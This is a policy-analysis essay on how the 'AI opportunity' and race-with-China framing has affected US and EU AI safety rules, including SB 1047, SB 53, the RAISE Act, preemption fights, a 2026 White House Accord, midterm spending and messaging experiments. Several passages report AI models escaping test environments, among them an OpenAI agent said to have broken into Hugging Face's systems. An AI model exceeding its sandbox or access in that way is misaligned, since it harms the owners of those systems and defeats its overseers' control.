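Her clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". Without Altman's qualification, he presented the forecast almost as fact, though he may not have taken the idea from Altman,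 since such hopes were common.

The evidence that senators took up industry's language of inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, telling senators that the AI genie "is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, about four months before Dally testified at the third. Leach also relies on selected quotations and does not count how often each group expressed each idea.

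Senators who accepted these ideas could still support strict regulation, though belief in inevitability may have removed a pause in AI development from the discussion. Blumenthal dismissed a pause by saying, "I don't think it's going to happen." But he also compared the industry to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which is an argument for more enforcement. That September, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence.

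### The race argument in policy

The race argument gives officials a reason to treat safety rules as a threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Abiri quotes, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style regulations. Technology companies used a version of this argument before ChatGPT existed. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

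Many scholars dispute that there is an AI race, or that competing is wise. Abiri instead accepts the competition and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He finds that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions.

Abiri disputes the claim that a lead in AI will last. He says AI capabilities spread quickly, and points to a measured performance gap between leading American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. He also disputes the claim that rules slow developers down substantially, arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Finally, he rejects the idea that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He thinks it would instead spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually lead governments to deploy systems that nobody can control.

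Abiri's reply to the first assumption is the most open to challenge. A narrow gap may mean a lead isn't worth much, but someone who fears China will conclude that the United States can't risk even a short delay. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might also grow instead of disappearing. On the second assumption, much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. The low cost of existing frontier safety laws supports his argument better. The third assumption matters most for catastrophic risk.

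Abiri finds similar thinking in China, although the government's private deliberations are hard to study. Chinese regulators drafted strict rules for generative AI in 2023, then removed a general licensing requirement from the final version. They kept security assessments, algorithm registration and controls on political content. American politicians who talk about being held back by regulation seldom mention that Chinese developers face these checks.

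Politicians who believe in an AI race can still support regulation. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but he also warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place". Both American parties want to stay ahead of China. Abiri notes that Republicans tend to warn against regulatory overreach, while Democrats tend to argue that well-designed rules can help America lead.

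In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but oppose racing. They argue that the United States might lose, that fear of falling behind could start a war, and that the competitors could neglect safety and lose control of AI far more intelligent than people. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could push it into one.

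If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, there is much less reason to hurry. But a government's intentions are hard to verify and can change quickly. This uncertainty is a reason to seek agreements that each side can check, but it only weakly supports skipping safety tests at home.

### Safety returns under another name

By the summer of 2026, the administration was taking some safety measures while still promising growth. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the order's purpose as advancing AI innovation to strengthen cybersecurity. Even people who wanted more oversight used the administration's language. In September, advocates asked Trump to publish the review framework, which was still confidential, and their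 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised his efforts to advance AI in an "innovative and safe manner".

A week earlier, a G20 meeting in North Carolina had produced a text that begins with AI's promise to "power a new era of industry" (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). Then, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which early reports called xAI and the White House later listed as SpaceX.

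The companies agreed to four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should also assess it, and a committee of independent board members should oversee them all. They also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

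The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows for the measures to be made law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres and ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

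Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in October with a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

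On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review their compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

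The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, which included testing by independent experts before release. On paper, it goes further by requiring permanent teams and board oversight. With the Accord, an administration that had spent its first year criticising the safety agenda returned to voluntary commitments, one of that agenda's main tools.

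The opportunity frame therefore didn't prevent the administration from acting on safety. The administration remained optimistic in its language while the dangers became harder to ignore, and the incidents of 2026 are a more likely cause of the Accord than any change in rhetoric. The frame may still have affected the choice of a voluntary agreement over a binding law, but Trump's dislike of regulation and the companies' preferences would also have favored a voluntary agreement.

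The American government now both promotes AI and supervises its safety, as it once did with nuclear power. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that AI must not share the fate of nuclear power, whose promise of abundance he said the world had "abandoned and left unrealized". The industry's history also supports a warning against combining promotion and regulation. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety, and that year the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the commission of putting the industry's growth ahead of safety, and public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of its own experts doubted its standards. In 1974, Congress voted to abolish the commission and split its work between a new Nuclear Regulatory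 Commission and a separate agency for energy research and development. Despite its conflicts of interest, the commission could refuse to license a reactor, whereas the Accord gives officials no power to block an AI model.

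## Has the message changed which AI laws pass?

Only a law could give officials the power to block a dangerous model. Legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have worked on AI safety laws, and opponents have warned that the rules would slow growth, drive companies away or help China. Some of the rules passed anyway. Since opponents made much the same argument each time, that argument alone can't explain the different outcomes. Other possible explanations include who was deciding, what they removed from the bills and what else was happening at the time.

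### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess its risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and have outside auditors check their work. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the industry.

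Wiener had softened the bill before it reached the governor. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, because critics worried about institutional overhead, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. *Guide to SB 1047* explains that under the final text, the attorney general could fine a developer for failing to take reasonable care only if the failure caused or materially enabled critical harm. Otherwise, the state could only seek a court order.

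*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported "staunch resistance" to SB 1047 from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told Wiener in a letter that the bill would threaten California's growth, slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The warning that people would leave was weak, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also names the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had recently founded an AI company, as a critic. She feared the bill would harm start-ups, academics and open models. But Anthropic told the governor, after Wiener accepted several of its amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

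The warnings about growth did not convince most legislators, who passed the bill by a wide margin. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Early in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and closed by saying that the state must not needlessly thwart the technology's promise. Michigan Public (2024) described the veto in the context of a global AI race, but the veto message doesn't mention China or any other foreign competitor.

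Most of the message is about the bill's design. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied to those models whether or not they were used in risky settings. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

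Newsom's complaint about size is hard to accept as his main reason for the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by the computing power used to train them and puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers. SB 53 differs most from the vetoed bill in how much it requires. The burden on the industry is therefore a more likely reason for the veto, whether Newsom was worried about California's economy or his own relations with the companies. Advisers and donors probably raised both concerns with him at once.

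### What California removed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The bill lost more provisions over the summer. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The table draws on the committee's two analyses and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

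| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Banned | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
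| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Stolen model weights, nobody injured | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable as theft alone |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |

Both versions of SB 53 shortened the deadline to 24 hours for an incident that threatened imminent death or serious injury. Another change broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

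The growth argument explains some of these changes much better than others. It clearly motivated the revenue test, which the committee added in July to avoid overburdening small start-ups. It may also explain why the state gave up the power to forbid a release, since a ban could delay a product far more than publishing a document would.

The opportunity message is a poor explanation for the smaller penalty, which looks more like the result of ordinary bargaining. A developer that obeys the law pays no fine, and for a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, even for the cheapest model covered. Cutting the fine does little for innovation, though it matters a good deal to a company that expects to break the rules or wants to limit its legal exposure.

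The legislature's removal of the audits also fits poorly with the official account. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and the experts he appointed recommended outside assessments. The committee had already answered the objection that the audits were premature by setting the start date at 2030, so that enough auditors could enter the business.

The new definition of an incident may matter more than the audits. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like this one would qualify only if it met another part of the definition, for example if the model had deceived its developer in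 a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" and that stronger measures had failed politically in California. This is a little harsh, because the law obliges a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and forbids misleading statements about its compliance. Commitments that a company could once drop quietly now have legal force. But the company still writes its own framework, and can change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

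Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written before Newsom decided to sign SB 53, listed reasons he might sign it that had little to do with growth. The bill came from his own experts, most of his Democratic constituents didn't trust developers to regulate themselves, and he might run for president in 2028. On the other side, the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". The leading developers already published safety frameworks, so they mostly did what the bill required. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around that kind of rule, even as governments turned against broader ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

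### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to report an event that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

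Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of it with language from California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

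The industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws probably had more influence here than the general promise of growth. Hochul presented the agreement as a common standard for the country's leading technology states. Companies have less reason to complain about a patchwork if two states have the same rules, but the easiest way for New York to match California's rules was to adopt California's weaker text. Hochul was also under pressure from Washington. Donald Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week earlier, and New York would be a less isolated target if its law resembled California's.

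So the argument helped weaken New York's law, which then made the argument somewhat less persuasive. By summer 2026, OpenAI was praising the states' "harmonized approaches".

### The fight over state laws

Companies that can't stop state bills one at a time can ask Congress to override them all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states that year. Supporters of the moratorium, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. They offered no federal safety rules in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

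The race argument failed less thoroughly than the lopsided vote suggests. A compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years collapsed just before the vote, and once defeat was certain, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Many of the most effective opponents were Republicans. Governors and state attorneys general defended the right of states to legislate, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians. Few of them talked about catastrophic risk. The episode does show that the promise of leading the world in AI was not enough to make senators give up state laws without getting anything in return.

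The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose rules the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so California and New York kept theirs. In Congress, Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* found that preemption was dividing the parties even on bills to protect children online.

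By 2026, supporters of preemption were offering federal rules for AI developers in return. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws on the development of AI models. Developers would have had to disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model and undergo audits. Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates models, a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

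The race with China was now an argument for a bill that regulated AI companies. MeriTalk quotes Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican supporters, saying that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. She wanted a national standard for how companies develop models.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft bill, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

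In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising both to protect Americans from catastrophic risk and to keep the United States "the global leader in AI". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a stronger text, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws.

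Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate to reject this bargain. They wanted the government to set binding standards and leave states free to go further. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison with the American cases because European officials had fewer large domestic AI companies to protect. Before proposing the law, the European Commission held a public consultation in 2020. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed 505 of the submissions from companies, charities, research institutes and other groups. Every type of group expressed concerns about AI and supported some mandatory rules. Businesses were less worried than the other groups and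 wanted laxer rules, and this gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

This suggests that businesses' views on regulation depend on what they stand to gain or lose, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted. In June 2023 about 150 executives warned in an open letter that Europe would "miss the chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde" if the AI Act was too strict. The EU adopted it the next year anyway, and the final law included duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal had not imposed.

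Companies may have more influence elsewhere than through written submissions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US federal AI rules or requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did. That counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments. They could still do so in private meetings, which leave no such record.

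The industry had more success in Europe after the law passed. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as a way to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

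In this case officials used the growth argument themselves, which makes its influence more plausible than in most of the American cases. They also had a practical reason to wait, because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late and the duties would have been hard to enforce without them. Pressure from the American government, which disliked the EU's technology rules, may also have contributed.

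The delay applies to "high-risk" AI, which in the Act mostly means AI that makes or supports decisions about people's jobs, credit, education or medical care. It has little to do with catastrophic risk, because the duties on general-purpose models, including models that could cause a catastrophe, began to apply in August 2025 and the Omnibus left them in place.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the American debate over AI regulation built campaign operations before the November 2026 midterm elections. They relied on *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

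The main network on the industry's side is Leading the Future. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its backers use the patchwork and race arguments to call for a single national framework.

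The rival network, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, a contribution that Stan notes was restricted to policy education. Dario Amodei and some of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs. Public First also has arms for each party, and in July it announced a $15 million effort to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Two smaller groups that Gage calls populists, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to turn AI industry money into a political liability.

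Press reports often mix up what donors gave and what the groups spent. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance laws, puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million by late September. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation. Gage's figures cover only the independent election spending that the groups had reported by 6 November, which was $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups together. Some of the gap between contributions and spending is unspent money, including more than $20 million that Leading the Future had left at the end. Non-profits can also pay for policy advertising that doesn't count as election spending.

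By this count, the industry's side was outspent, although its backers had given their network more. The count leaves out other political money, such as the $25 million Brockman personally gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

Many of the election advertisements had little to do with AI's benefits. Early in 2026, Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, a RAISE Act sponsor running for Congress in New York, over his past work at the data company Palantir and its contracts with immigration authorities. Its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, as an ally of Trump. The crypto industry spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements that rarely mentioned crypto, and the Campaign Legal Center thinks the AI donors copied that approach. Public First did sometimes talk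 about AI. One of its early advertisements praised Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for trying to keep advanced chips out of China, so the safety side appealed to national rivalry too.

The network made its case for AI more directly outside the races. In late 2025 its advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for a national framework. But in a race, an advertisement about immigration could help defeat a supporter of AI regulation without persuading voters that AI is an opportunity. Spending on the races may still affect policy by making other legislators afraid to sponsor a bill.

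If that was the aim, the results were disappointing. By Gage's account, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it picked, including a Senate race in South Carolina, and most of its winners held safe seats. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of its Republicans lost. All of Tomorrow Together's and Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets were defeated.

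Party explains most of this. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. Leaving aside safe seats, Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom the two main networks supported. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The race in Florida's 25th district separates the two explanations because the networks backed opposing candidates. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First.

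The populists' record is just as hard to interpret, since nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans and the country swung to the Democrats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat who lost in a Los Angeles district, which that swing can't explain. Local votes on data centres went against the industry almost everywhere, which also suggests that some of the hostility was about AI. But these results don't show how many votes a candidate's position on frontier safety wins or loses.

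### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

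The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months, a long time at the present pace of AI development, though emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once.

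None of the three would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Congress was considering these safety rules eighteen months after it had considered preempting state laws without setting any safety rules.

The sponsors still talk about opportunity. Beyer hopes for "an age of responsible AI innovation", and Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that AI "undoubtedly holds great opportunity" just before describing developers losing control of their agents. The main change has been in the evidence of danger. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. The break-in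 at Hugging Face followed in July, and the election reduced fear of the industry's money.

SB 1047 is the most plausible case of the growth argument blocking a rule. A single governor overruled a large majority of legislators and gave innovation as one of his reasons. The argument probably weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and in Europe it helped delay duties that have little to do with catastrophe. It failed to win a moratorium in 2025, and it has not stopped legislators from considering strong bills in 2026. It succeeded mostly when a governor made the decision or a text was being negotiated, and its clearest defeat came in an open vote. This pattern doesn't show whether the argument or the people making it had the effect, because lobbyists and donors also have the most access in private negotiations.

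The opportunity message may also have contributed to the lack of any federal frontier law so far. But Congress has failed for years to pass broad laws on privacy and social media, so it might have done nothing about AI even without that message. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, which lacks preemption. This is a sign of how much the old argument about a patchwork of state laws still matters to Republicans. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposals in the next one, and Trump could veto whatever it passes.

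## Does optimistic messaging lower public support for regulation?

If hearing about AI's benefits made voters stop wanting AI safety laws, legislators would have less reason to pass them. Researchers can test this by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their support for regulation with that of a control group that saw no message.

In these experiments, optimistic messages reduce support for regulation slightly or not at all. Warnings raise support, usually by more than optimistic messages reduce it. The messages are mostly about jobs, energy and daily life, and none of the experiments tests whether optimism weakens support for rules against catastrophic risk.

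### Messages about energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one of several short texts about AI and the environment. The positive version said AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with other measures. The negative version said putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of the readers of each version were told the information came from a scientist, and the other half were told it came from a news article.

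The texts changed people's beliefs about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average rating was 8.5. Positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points, and negative texts lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The control group averaged 41.65 on a similar scale. Positive texts lowered support by 4.2 points, and negative texts raised it by 5.4.

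The 4.2-point drop could easily be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a drop at least that large if the texts had no effect, was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which is more lenient because it counts only changes in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-sided test gives 0.138 for the positive texts and 0.053 for the negative ones. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists "lower support for regulation" among the effects of positive messaging, a firmer claim than either test supports.

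The result also doesn't rule out an effect from positive texts. Brodeur and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The drop was less than half that size, by a rough calculation from their published figures. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1.

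Positive texts had a far stronger effect on support for subsidies. Support for publicly funding AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points, from an average of 6.7 in the control group. Much of this increase probably came from how closely the text matched the question, since people had just read that AI saves energy in buildings. That is a much better reason to subsidise smart heating than to exempt a data centre from pollution rules.

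The positive texts also made people more interested in buying AI products. Readers favored AI-enabled thermostats and fridges more, and those without a paid chatbot subscription became more willing to buy one, even though the text was about buildings. This kind of message may therefore bring a company customers even if it does little to weaken regulation.

### Speeches by an invented politician

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages closer to the political debate. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Everyone outside the control group read one of three versions of a short speech by a fictitious politician. The researchers had registered all three versions before the survey began.

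The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and more opportunities for everyone. The speaker vowed that the "march of technology is not stopped because of misplaced fears". The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to promote AI and protect workers.

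Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and why. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention. Later they could say whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and 45 percent of the control group were willing. The table shows how each speech changed these answers, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Gives a pro-market argument | Willing to sign a petition |
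|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change | No clear change |

The optimistic speech changed people's arguments more than their conclusions. Many more of them argued for markets, but most still wanted politicians to act. The 2.6-point fall would reduce support from 64 to about 61 percent. It came entirely from people who were pessimistic about AI and jobs before reading the speech.

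Even that small fall depends on how the data are analysed. It is statistically significant when the researchers adjust for age, occupation and other characteristics (p = 0.033), but not in a simpler comparison (p = 0.095). When they exclude people who failed an attention check, the fall shrinks to 1.5 points and is no longer significant. The effect of the pessimistic speech holds up in all of these tests.

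The fall was 5.7 points in the United States and 2.4 in Germany, and there was none in Italy. The American figure is clear enough on its own to take seriously, and American voters have the most influence over the laws that bind frontier developers. But Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between the countries overall, so the variation may be partly due to chance.

The question was vague, because a politician can intervene by subsidising AI as well as by restricting it. Participants also chose from a list of nine specific policies. Those who had read the optimistic speech were slightly more likely to choose constraints on big technology companies, which meant stronger regulation of AI and social media or breaking up monopolies. The other two speeches had a similar effect, so reading anything about AI may have led people to choose more policies.

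The optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points. This may matter more to legislators than its effect on opinion, because they hear from people who sign petitions and not from those who only hold an opinion. But the balanced speech discouraged signing just as much, mostly for the optimistic petition. Only around 3 percent of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers could not trace those signatures back to the speeches.

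### News stories and trust

In an experiment published in the journal Science Communication, about 1,700 Americans read one of two mock news articles in May 2024, each just over 400 words long. One, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons tailored to each child. The other described what might go wrong in the same areas. A control group of 1,330 people saw only a definition of AI.

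The hopeful article improved people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the warning worsened them by 0.80. Support for further AI development also rose with the hopeful article and fell with the warning.

The researchers did not find that the hopeful article made readers care less about federal regulation of AI, although they had predicted it would. The warning raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. It also made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, while the hopeful article had no significant effect on that view. This experiment measured opinions about regulating AI development more directly than any of the others, and its hopeful message was detailed enough to change other opinions.

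Short messages seem to have even less effect. In an earlier American experiment, people read a single sentence about AI, some with pictures. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after a hopeful sentence, 55 percent after one that warned of danger and 58 percent after neither.

Optimistic stories might still weaken demand for regulation indirectly, by making people trust AI. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) used two German experiments to test whether such stories affect trust. In one, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed progress for some readers and risk for others.

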